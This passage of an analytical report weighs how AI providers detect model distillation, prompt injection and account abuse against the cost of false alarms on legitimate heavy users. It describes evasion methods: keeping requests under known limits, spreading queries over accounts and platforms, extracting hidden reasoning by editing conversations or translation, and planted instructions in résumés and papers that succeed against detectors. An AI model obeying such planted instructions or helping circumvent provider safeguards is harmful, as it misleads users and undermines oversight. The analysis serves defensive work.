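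But a false-positive rate of 0.1% doesn't guarantee a reliable starting list. If one request in 10,000 came from a campaign, at most about 9% of the flags would be correct, so a provider would need repeated flags or other evidence for each account. The AUC in Khilar's tests fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the starting accounts were wrong.

Searching without any known accounts was much less successful. The method failed to find the simulated pools in all three hours of Chutes traffic, although it did find a real group of 46 accounts. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If somebody had assigned those requests at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, so a range of eight is far too narrow to be chance. The usual test statistic,

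$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\bar x}$$

where $x_i$ is each account's count and $\bar x$ the average, would be about 45 for random assignment, and here it was 0.89. None of the 46 counts was remarkable on its own. Their near-equality was strong evidence that one program was dealing out the requests in turn.

An attacker can avoid timing detection by making accounts behave like independent customers, but this may slow the campaign. In simulations with tight limits on both requests per account and simultaneous requests, the best undetected campaigns ran at 55% to 61% of their normal speed. When each account could send 15 requests a minute, hiding barely slowed the campaign. Anthropic's standard limits start at 1,000 requests a minute, which would be even looser. A rate limit can therefore support timing detection only if it is low enough to hinder many ordinary businesses.

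Shared software doesn't prove bad intent either. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the classifier gave it the same label as a campaign. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, only one alarm in 11 will point to a campaign, even if the method never mistakes independent users for a group. The 46 accounts on Chutes may also have been legitimate. In another hour, 16 accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, and each account used a different model, as you would expect from somebody comparing models.

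## What the rules cost legitimate users

Lawyers reviewing contracts, programmers working with coding agents and companies sorting support tickets in batches all send the long or frequent requests that length and volume rules flag. How often the rules flag these users depends on the length and frequency of their requests, which vary widely by type of work.

### Who sends long inputs and many requests

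A lawyer who uploads 20 contracts of 50 pages each sends over 600,000 tokens. A researcher comparing 15 papers of 10,000 tokens each sends 150,000.

Coding agents reach similar lengths without anyone uploading a large document. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) follows one real session through 261 steps. At the first step, standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the input. By the last step, 84.3% was the agent's own history, mostly tool calls and their results. The model processed 166,721 tokens of context to produce a 151-token action.

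High volume also has ordinary causes. A team evaluating a model may send it thousands of benchmark questions in an afternoon, which Khilar's monitor often misclassified as distillation. Batch jobs can send far more. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent through Chutes between April 2025 and April 2026, and reported the results in *A Year in LLM Serving*. The average was about 19,400 requests per user, but most users sent relatively few, and a small number sent very many to a wide range of models. The researchers suggest that these heavy users were automated applications, proxy services, agents or programs that choose a model for each request. Some activity recurred at regular intervals, as scheduled jobs would.

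About half of the repeat requests from a user to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. That speed shows only that software was sending the requests, which is normal for an API customer. The records don't distinguish legitimate users from attackers, and some of the heaviest users may have been relays.

### How long ordinary requests are

Early chatbot conversations are a misleading guide to current traffic. In two widely used collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the median prompt has 42 tokens and the averages are about 100 and 208, according to *Denoising Surface* (2026). The Chutes requests averaged about 5,850 input tokens, and the median was in the thousands every month.

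Programming accounts for much of the growth in prompt length. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while requests in other categories stayed much shorter and grew little. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by November.

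Agents have since come to use nearly five times as many tokens as people do on OpenRouter, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*.

The most detailed figures on coding agents come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows input tokens per model call, split into those the provider read from its cache and those it had to process from scratch.

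| Input tokens per call | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cached | 59,949 | 126,180 | 467,082 | 918,111 |
| Codex, cached | 67,456 | 115,584 | 201,600 | 231,040 |
| Claude Code, uncached | 384 | 857 | 5,342 | 232,206 |
| Codex, uncached | 406 | 886 | 8,310 | 121,009 |

A limit of 100,000 tokens on total context would flag more than half of the calls from either agent. The same limit on uncached tokens would flag 1% to 10% of them. Many of the remaining flags would follow a break, because the cache expires while the developer is away and the whole conversation then counts as uncached. The developers recorded their own research work, so programmers elsewhere may have shorter sessions.

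Raising the threshold removes false positives only slowly. *ServeGen* (2025) found that input lengths on a production service have a "fat tail", which a Pareto distribution describes well. In such a tail, the share of requests longer than $t$ tokens is

$$P(\text{length}>t)=\left(\frac{m}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $m$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1.5 and that 1% of legitimate requests exceed 100,000 tokens. Doubling the threshold to 200,000 still flags 0.35% of them, or 3,500 in every million.

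### How an overall rate hides the burden

Suppose a rule flags every request over 100,000 tokens, and 1% of legitimate requests are that long. The false-positive rate is 1% overall but 100% for those long requests, so all the false positives fall on the people who send them.

Counting affected customers can make the rule look even better. If a service has 50,000 customers who send a million requests a day, 100 of them could be responsible for all 10,000 long requests. The provider could truthfully report that the rule affects 0.2% of customers, even though it flags 100 requests from each of them every day.

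The overall rate is a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of legitimate requests and $\mathrm{FPR}_g$ is the group's own false-positive rate. It can therefore change when the mix of customers changes, even if nobody behaves differently. If coding agents send 10% of legitimate requests and half of theirs exceed the limit, they alone contribute 5 percentage points to the overall rate. If their share grows to 40%, they contribute 20 points.

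A flag is also no evidence of misuse by the customers the rule flags most. If a law firm's legitimate requests all exceed the threshold, the probability of a flag given legitimate use is 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1. If a thief stole the firm's API key and sent short prompts, the rule would flag all of the firm's requests and none of the thief's.

A separate threshold for each customer, based on past use, would make the firm's contracts look normal. But a customer who adopts a coding agent may go from 500 tokens a request to 100,000 overnight.

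### Why scanning in pieces multiplies false alarms

Splitting long inputs into pieces helped classifiers find hidden attacks in the LongGuard tests, but every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per piece and errors are independent, a harmless document of 200 pieces has a false-positive rate of $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. That is about 180 times the rate for a one-piece prompt, even though the classifier is equally accurate on every piece. To bring the document's rate back to 0.1%, the provider would need a per-piece rate of about one in 200,000. A threshold that strict would usually miss more attacks.

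Errors within a document are rarely independent, because its pieces share a subject, an author and a style. With the same average error rate per piece, the document's rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the pieces always triggered together, to 20%, if no two ever did. When errors tend to occur together, the document's rate is usually below the 18% expected if they were independent.

Dependence can also concentrate the errors on particular users. Suppose one document in 100 is a toxicology manual, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the manual's pieces and nothing else. The average rate per piece is still 0.1%. Only 1% of documents now trigger an alarm, but a 200-piece toxicology manual almost always does. A provider that looked only at the overall alarm rate would think the problem had almost disappeared, even though toxicologists would find the service unusable.

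To learn its own scanner's false-alarm rate, a provider has to measure it on whole documents, grouped by length and subject. Extrapolating from short test prompts could give a rate that is far too high overall and far too low for some customers.

### How detectors perform on long documents

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested defences against prompt injection on four tasks: reviewing research papers, screening résumés, reviewing code and summarising emails. For each task, they used 100 synthetic examples and a collection of real documents, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The planted instructions were meant to change the result, for instance by getting a paper a high score or an unqualified applicant onto a shortlist.

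The table shows how nine detectors performed on the synthetic documents. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 95–100% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 79–100% |
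| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 2–63% |
| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 0% |

Four of the nine gave the same answer for every document, so their flags carried no information. Most of the others either flagged a large share of harmless documents or missed many attacks. The results were similar on the real documents.

Attention Tracker looks like a less reasonable compromise when attacks are rare. It caught every attack in the synthetic résumés but also flagged 35% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 5 of an employer's 5,000 applicants had planted instructions, it would flag all 5 along with about 1,750 honest applicants. Much of the harm from those errors would fall on the applicants, who didn't choose the detector and might never learn why they were rejected.

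PIShield did best at avoiding false alarms, but each task had only 100 harmless documents. With a sample that small, a detector with an actual false-positive rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. PIShield caught a respectable 87% of attacks on code reviews but only 15% on email summaries.

Splitting documents into smaller pieces made the detectors miss fewer attacks but raise many more false alarms. Liu and colleagues found no piece size at which any detector balanced the two well.

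The researchers also tested defences meant to make a model ignore planted instructions, including MetaSecAlign 8B, a small model fine-tuned for this purpose. On three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, attacks against it succeeded at most 1% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers varied how much of each paper the model received, keeping the papers and the attack the same.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
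|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

These are the attack's success rates. PromptLocate is a defence that tries to find and remove the planted text. Without a defence, length made little difference, so most of the increase in the other columns must come from the defences getting weaker. The researchers suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that the position of the instruction may matter, but they tested neither explanation.

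These results come mainly from small open models, but newer models are vulnerable too. On GPT-5.6 with no added defence, the strongest manually written attack succeeded an average of 61% of the time across the four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no attack. Providers therefore have good reason to check long documents, but can't assume that a detector tested on short prompts will work well on them.

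### Limits on heavy subscribers

Some limits affect legitimate users by design. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, on top of its existing five-hour limits. It said some people were running Claude Code continuously in the background, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access in breach of its rules. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, though someone whose agent worked all day could be among them. Subscribers on the most expensive plans could buy additional use at API prices.

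Anthropic limits usage because some users share or resell accounts, which is misuse, and because others run an agent all day, which is only expensive. The same limit applies to both, and reaching it doesn't show which one is happening.

A flat fee is hard to combine with unlimited use because a few sessions cost far more than the rest. In the developers' sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61 at API prices and the average $9.70, while the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. Two sessions of that size would exceed the price of a $200 monthly subscription. A provider's own costs differ from API prices, but the gap between typical and heavy users would remain.

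Requests with long contexts can also slow down other users' requests. In one experiment in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a request with a 10,000-token context took 8.0 milliseconds to produce each token when it ran alone on a server. Adding one 128,000-token request to the server raised this to 11.1 milliseconds, and adding two raised it to 14.4, an 80% increase over running alone. A provider could reasonably limit such long requests, or move them to separate servers, without suspecting anyone of an attack.

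Rate limits can also block legitimate users whose requests arrive in short bursts. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a commercial platform. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of an hour's traffic for the steadiest group of models and up to 18% for the group with the most concentrated traffic, so the rate in those seconds was roughly two to four times the hourly average. If a provider enforced a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, it would refuse most of an agent's ten simultaneous calls, even if the agent sent nothing else that minute.

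Limits can make legitimate customers look more like attackers. Nixon and colleagues saw groups of users become active on the same model at the same times and suggested that somebody might be spreading work over several accounts to stay within platform limits. A company that does this may be breaking the provider's rules, but its traffic resembles that of a distillation campaign even if it isn't using the answers to train a model.

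A cap on context length is less disruptive if the agent can summarise its history and continue. Of 3,170 such summaries in the production sessions, 99% shortened the context by more than 70%. But they took 156 seconds on average, and a summary can omit a detail the agent needs later. A lawyer checking whether two clauses conflict can't replace the contract with a summary.

### Comparing a block, a delay, a check and a review

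The harm from a block depends on when it happens. A person asking a single question loses one answer and can try again elsewhere. If the provider blocks the 261st call in an agent's session, the customer may lose hours of work and has already paid for the first 260 calls. Sometimes the customer also pays for the blocked call.

A delay matters less for a batch job that runs overnight, but it can be expensive for an agent. In the production sessions, the provider's cache expired after five minutes. At the Claude Opus 4.6 prices used in the study, reading 166,721 cached tokens costs about $0.08, while processing and caching them again costs about $1.04. A ten-minute hold would therefore make the next call's input about 12 times as expensive.

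An automated check is usually much faster. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested checks on 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and detection rates.

| Model used as the check | Time added | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
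|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.5 seconds | 74% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.5 seconds | 87% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.7 seconds | 83% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0 seconds | 79% | 0.4% |

The harmless prompts deliberately included legitimate commands that resembled attacks, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic. Singapore's government uses the Gemini model in its live service. In the TraceLab data, developers' agents made an average of 8.8 model calls per request. A 1.5-second check on each call would add about 13 seconds to an average response time of 4.3 minutes. Running the check while the model prepares its answer would avoid most of that delay.

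Human review can consider context, but it is slow, and the reviewer has to read what the customer sent. If that is a law firm's contracts or a hospital's records, the loss of privacy may do more harm than the delay. The customer may also have promised its own clients that no outsider would see the documents.

A provider can compare these costs with the harm from missed attacks. Let $C$ be the average cost of a response to a legitimate request and $B$ the average harm it prevents when the request is an attack. With $\pi$ as the base rate, responding to a flag is worthwhile if

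$$\mathrm{LR}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C}{B}$$

The next table applies this to a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack and each successful attack does $10,000 of harm. These figures and most of the costs are invented. The automated check costs 2 cents to run and has the Gemini model's error rates, and each wrongful block costs the customer $20.

| Response to a flag | Cost per legitimate request | Attacks stopped | Likelihood ratio needed |
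|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate block | $20.00 | 100% | 20 |
| Ten-minute delay | $1.00 | 5% | 20 |
| Human review | $6.00 | 90% | 6.7 |
| Automated check, then a block if it finds an attack | $0.80 | 87% | 0.9 |

The delay is ineffective against most attacks because they work just as well ten minutes later. It would be more useful against an attack that needs thousands of attempts. The length rule for ordinary jailbreaks in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which would justify only the automated check.

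A required ratio below 1 means the check is worth running even on requests that no rule has flagged, so the provider wouldn't need a length rule to choose which requests to check. That changes if the check is less accurate on long inputs. If scanning in pieces wrongly blocked 18% of long documents, the cost per legitimate request would rise to $3.62 and the required ratio to about 4.2, even if the scan still caught 87% of attacks.

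The result also depends heavily on the estimated harm. If an average attack did $10 million of damage, the formula would justify an immediate block at a ratio of 0.02, which would block almost everyone. A provider worried about rare but catastrophic misuse therefore needs a separate estimate for the requests that could lead to it, based on their subject as well as their length.

The customers flagged by a length or volume rule send the longest documents and run the longest sessions, so a wrongful block probably harms them more than it would harm the average customer. A provider that chose its threshold using the average harm across all its customers would set it too low.

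## How attackers and providers respond to fixed limits

Once attackers learn to stay below a fixed limit, exceeding it is no longer useful evidence of an attack, but the limit still blocks legitimate users' long contracts and overnight batch jobs. Even if no attacker crosses it, the limit can still make an attack slower or more expensive, depending on what the attacker gives up to stay below it.

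### Why a known limit loses value as evidence

Suppose that a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of legitimate requests exceed a limit, so the likelihood ratio is $d/f$. If a share $a$ of the attackers who used to cross the limit now stay below it, the ratio becomes

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{(1-a)\,d}{f}$$

The table applies this to a 50,000-token limit on a service where one request in 1,000 is an attack. All the figures are invented.

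| Stage | Attacks over the limit | Legitimate requests over the limit | Likelihood ratio | Flags per million requests | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't know the limit | 40% | 1% | 40 | 10,390 | 400 |
| 90% of those who crossed it adapt | 4% | 1% | 4 | 10,030 | 40 |
| Legitimate requests also get longer | 4% | 5% | 0.8 | 49,990 | 40 |

Legitimate requests cause nearly all the flags, so the number of flags barely changes when the attackers adapt. A provider that watched only this number wouldn't notice that the rule had lost most of its value.

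Attackers can usually choose how long a prompt is, but a lawyer who needs a client's contract reviewed can't shorten it. Some attackers would lose little by keeping their prompts under a fixed limit, though those whose attacks rely on length would lose more. In Anthropic's 2024 tests, a many-shot attack with 128 examples took about 44,000 tokens, so a limit above that length would not have affected it.

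Query limits lose their value in the same way. In the earlier example, a threshold of 300 requests a day flagged 10,000 legitimate accounts and all 3,500 accounts in a campaign like Alibaba's, so 26% of the flags were correct. If the campaign kept every account at 299 requests a day, it would need about 5,600 accounts to send 151 million queries in 90 days. The threshold would then flag the same 10,000 legitimate accounts and none of the campaign's.

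If a provider visibly refuses every request over a fixed limit, keeping the limit secret only delays attackers from finding it. Each refusal or acceptance can halve the range where the limit might lie, so an attacker who knows it is below a million tokens could find it to within 1,000 tokens in about ten tries. Attackers learn much less from a rule that only flags requests for later review.

A provider could instead look for accounts that stay just under the limit, but many of those accounts would belong to legitimate customers. If the limit is 100 requests a day, customers who would otherwise send 150 or 500 also stop at 100.

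### How many accounts a copier needs

To collect $N$ queries in $T$ days under a limit of $q$ per account per day, a copier needs at least

$$A=\frac{N}{qT}$$

accounts. Three million queries in 30 days at 100 a day would take 1,000 accounts. Halving the limit would double that number, and a copier who could wait 60 days would need only half as many.

The formula holds only if every account lasts until the copying is finished. If the provider bans accounts after an average of $L$ days, each one supplies $qL$ queries, and the copier has to open $N/(qL)$ accounts in total. If $L$ is three days, the copier needs 10,000 accounts.

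If each query costs $c$ and each account costs $k$ to obtain, the copier pays

$$c+\frac{k}{qL}$$

per query. The table uses invented prices for the same three million queries, which cost $90,000 at 3 cents each.

| Cost of an account | Account lasts | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 30 days | 1,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| $5 | 3 days | 10,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
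| $100 | 30 days | 1,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| $100 | 3 days | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,090,000 |

When accounts are cheap and long-lasting, getting enough of them adds less than 6% to the copier's total cost. Faster bans alone raise the total by about half and more expensive accounts alone double it, but the two together raise it more than elevenfold.

Identity checks can make accounts more expensive for a copier without burdening ordinary customers much, because a legitimate customer usually has to pass the check once, while the copier has to get past it for every new account. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic has tightened some of its verification requirements. But Anthropic says proxy services use false identities and stolen payment cards, which may cost much less than a real person's cooperation. They also use stolen API keys, which give them access to accounts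 whose owners have already passed any checks.

### What US agencies observed and recommended

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described how Chinese AI companies avoid providers' controls when distilling models. The agencies said the companies spread requests across model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators, which resell access to many models and automatically obscure information about the user. When a provider blocks one route, software switches the traffic to another. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

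Attackers can weaken limits that each platform enforces separately by using several platforms. If one false identity can open an account on each of four platforms, a limit of 100 queries a day per account becomes 400 per identity. The copier in the example would still need 1,000 accounts, but only 250 identities. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing AI companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would need.

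The agencies also recommend watching three features of usage that depend more on context than a simple count does. The first is how much a customer uses relative to their subscription. A one-person plan may reach its maximum every day if a whole team shares it. This comparison avoids flagging a large company merely for its size, but it can still flag a programmer whose agent runs all day.

A copier can keep this ratio low by buying more subscriptions. SecureWorld says the advisory describes StepFun, one of the accused companies, balancing sessions across a pool of employee accounts. If a pool has enough work to fill 50 subscriptions, spreading it evenly over 100 would reduce each one's use to 50% of its allowance but double the subscription cost.

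Another feature is that the account runs at maximum use as soon as it opens. Many businesses start with a few tests and send more requests as their product develops, whereas a copier who expects a ban within days has a reason to use the account fully at once. But a company moving an established product from another provider may also start at full volume.

The third is throughput as high as a large enterprise's. It is most informative when nothing else suggests that the account belongs to a large enterprise, although a small company with a suddenly popular app would look the same.

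A provider can build the second of these ideas into a graduated limit, which starts low and rises over time. Suppose that the daily limit rises steadily from zero to $q$ over $R$ days. An account banned after $L$ days, with $L$ no longer than $R$, could send about $qL^2/2R$ queries instead of $qL$. The copier would therefore need

$$\frac{qL}{qL^2/2R}=\frac{2R}{L}$$

times as many accounts. With a 30-day increase and bans after three days, that is 20 times as many, or 200,000 instead of 10,000. The limit should rise with paid use that raises no flags, since a copier could otherwise open accounts early and leave them idle. Customers with an existing product would need a faster route, such as a stricter identity check or a prepaid contract.

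### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The advisory also recommends subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. According to SecureWorld, a provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a copier who knew would switch to another route.

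Secrecy about weakened answers may harm wrongly suspected customers more than it protects the provider. According to the advisory, the copiers already test answer quality to detect countermeasures. An ordinary company may not run such tests, and could build a product on weaker answers without knowing why they had got worse. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users now have reason to wonder whether they are getting weaker answers.

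A defence that alters a model's answers to hinder copying also has to work against an attacker who can send the same prompt again. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about such a defence is meaningless without assumptions about three things: how many queries the attacker can make in total, how many different prompts they can use, and what the API lets them control and see.

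Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on its answers learns less. The original evaluation used 5,231 school maths problems and let the attacker submit each one once. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% but also reduced the teacher's by 20%. When Libon and colleagues doubled the number of queries and cleaned up the answers, the student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings they tested.

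Doubling the queries would be easy under most account limits. At 100 queries a day per account for 30 days, the copier would need four accounts instead of two. The campaign of three million queries would need another 1,000 accounts, which would matter only if accounts were expensive.

The defence made the teacher wrong more often, so honest users would have to repeat questions to get correct answers. At the stronger settings, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy when the attacker made as many queries as an honest user would need. A provider therefore couldn't stop the attacker's retries by lowering the query limit without also stopping honest users' retries. Altering only suspicious accounts' answers would spare most honest users, but the provider would need a reliable way to identify those accounts.

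The attacker also used an API feature that let it write the beginning of each reply, which improved the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. Claude models from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onward no longer offer this feature. The experiment shows that testing with one query per prompt can make a weak defence look strong, but it covered only one defence, one set of maths problems and small models, so other defences may hold up better.

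### Anthropic's defences in October 2026

Anthropic reported in October that its safeguards reduced the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If the whole reduction came from fewer queries yielding usable reasoning, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as many queries to get as much reasoning as before. The campaign in the example would need 10,000 to 100,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

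This estimate comes from Anthropic and includes only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a technique that its monitors missed, the actual reduction would be smaller.

One of the changes, preserved thinking, makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic sends the reasoning to API users in encrypted blocks, and the users' software returns these with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the block, and returns an error if they don't.

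Anthropic first applied this check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. A cut-off date is also a fixed limit that makes older accounts more valuable to copiers. On the later Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. On these and two other models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block. A banned copier therefore can't simply open a new account and continue from saved conversations.

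Anthropic's distillation classifier also blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it has stopped new methods, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours.

Fast bans work much better alongside a limit on queries. At 1,000 queries a minute, an account could send 120,000 in two hours, so an attacker could send three million from 25 accounts. With a limit of 100 a day, the attacker would need 30,000 accounts, even if each one used its whole allowance before the ban.

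Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face tighter usage limits. 许 also reports that on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If every request costs $c$, blocked or not, and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, each success costs $c/s$ on average. At 5 cents a request, someone extracting reasoning whose attempts fail 99% of the time pays $5 per success, while a legitimate user whose requests fail 0.1% of the time pays 5.005 cents.

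These charges would add up over a large campaign, but they wouldn't stop a company from looking for a method that works. The lab that tested over 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid about $600 at that price. Tighter limits could interrupt such a test much sooner.

Suppose an account starts each day with a limit of 1,000 requests, and each flag halves it. An attacker whose requests are flagged half the time would have to stop after about 14 requests. A customer who sends 300 requests a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would get two or more flags on fewer than 4% of days, if the errors were independent. But if the limit never reset, the customer would typically get about four false flags in the first month, reducing the limit to about 60 requests a day, a fifth of what the customer needs. A graduated penalty therefore has to let the limit recover, or it will eventually shut out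 heavy users who have done nothing wrong.

The new defences may also require developers to rewrite software that summarises old messages, inserts reminders or changes an agent's tools during a conversation. Developers can instead let the API remove the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens. Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

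许 reports that Anthropic also gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company acknowledged that providers have a financial reason to do nothing, since illicit distillers are still paying customers. It urged other developers to adopt similar defences because distillers could otherwise move to models with weaker protection.

Copiers can still learn from a model when its full reasoning is hidden. In an Anthropic test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. How much of the benefit the summaries preserved depends on the student's score before training.

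The gap might also shrink with further training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises evaluations, including one by Anthropic, that test the student immediately after distillation. A capable developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. According to the paper, this can make defences ineffective, including some that companies already use widely. A defence that looks strong immediately after distillation may therefore only increase the amount of training the copier has to do.

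### Fixed, per-customer and random limits

Changing how a provider sets a limit affects both how attackers can avoid it and which customers it inconveniences.

| Method | How an attacker can adapt | Legitimate users most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Stay below it and use more accounts | Those whose normal use is heavy |
| Limit based on past use | Increase use gradually | New customers and those whose work changes suddenly |
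| Randomly changing limit | Stay below the lowest value | Those whose use falls within the range |
| Random checks of requests | Make each request look ordinary | Those whose subjects cause false alarms |

A limit based on past use is especially helpful against stolen API keys. A thief who triples a company's usual traffic may stand out even if the total is far below the platform's rate limit. But someone trying to copy a model can build up a history. If an account may send 1.5 times as many queries each week as the week before, one that starts at 10 a day can reach 256 a day after eight weeks. The limit would still slow the copying considerably, because the account would have sent about 3,400 queries in those weeks, compared with 14,400 if it had sent 256 a day from the start.

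Changing a limit at random makes it harder to find but doesn't necessarily make it better. Suppose each account's limit is redrawn every day, with every value from 50 to 150 equally likely. An attacker who knows the range can safely send 50 queries a day, just as under a fixed limit of 50. A legitimate customer who needs slightly more than 100 will hit the limit on about half the days and can't plan around it.

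Random checks avoid this problem because attackers can't escape them by staying under a limit. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests and 100,000 campaign requests a day, and the provider runs a classifier on a random 1% of each. If the classifier recognises 5% of the campaign requests it checks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, it will produce about 50 correct flags and 10 false ones a day. Splitting the campaign among more accounts doesn't change these numbers.

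Spreading the campaign over many more accounts protects most of them from being flagged. Over 30 days, the campaign would receive about 1,500 flags. If it used 1,000 accounts, about 78% of them would get at least one flag, compared with at most 1.5% if it used 100,000. The provider would know that a campaign was under way but would need a way to link accounts to find the rest.

Random checks also depend on the classifier recognising at least some individual requests as suspicious. A copier can make requests look more ordinary, but in Khilar's first study, the simulated campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of the training gain. A relay passes on ordinary requests from its customers, so checking more of its traffic may reveal very little.
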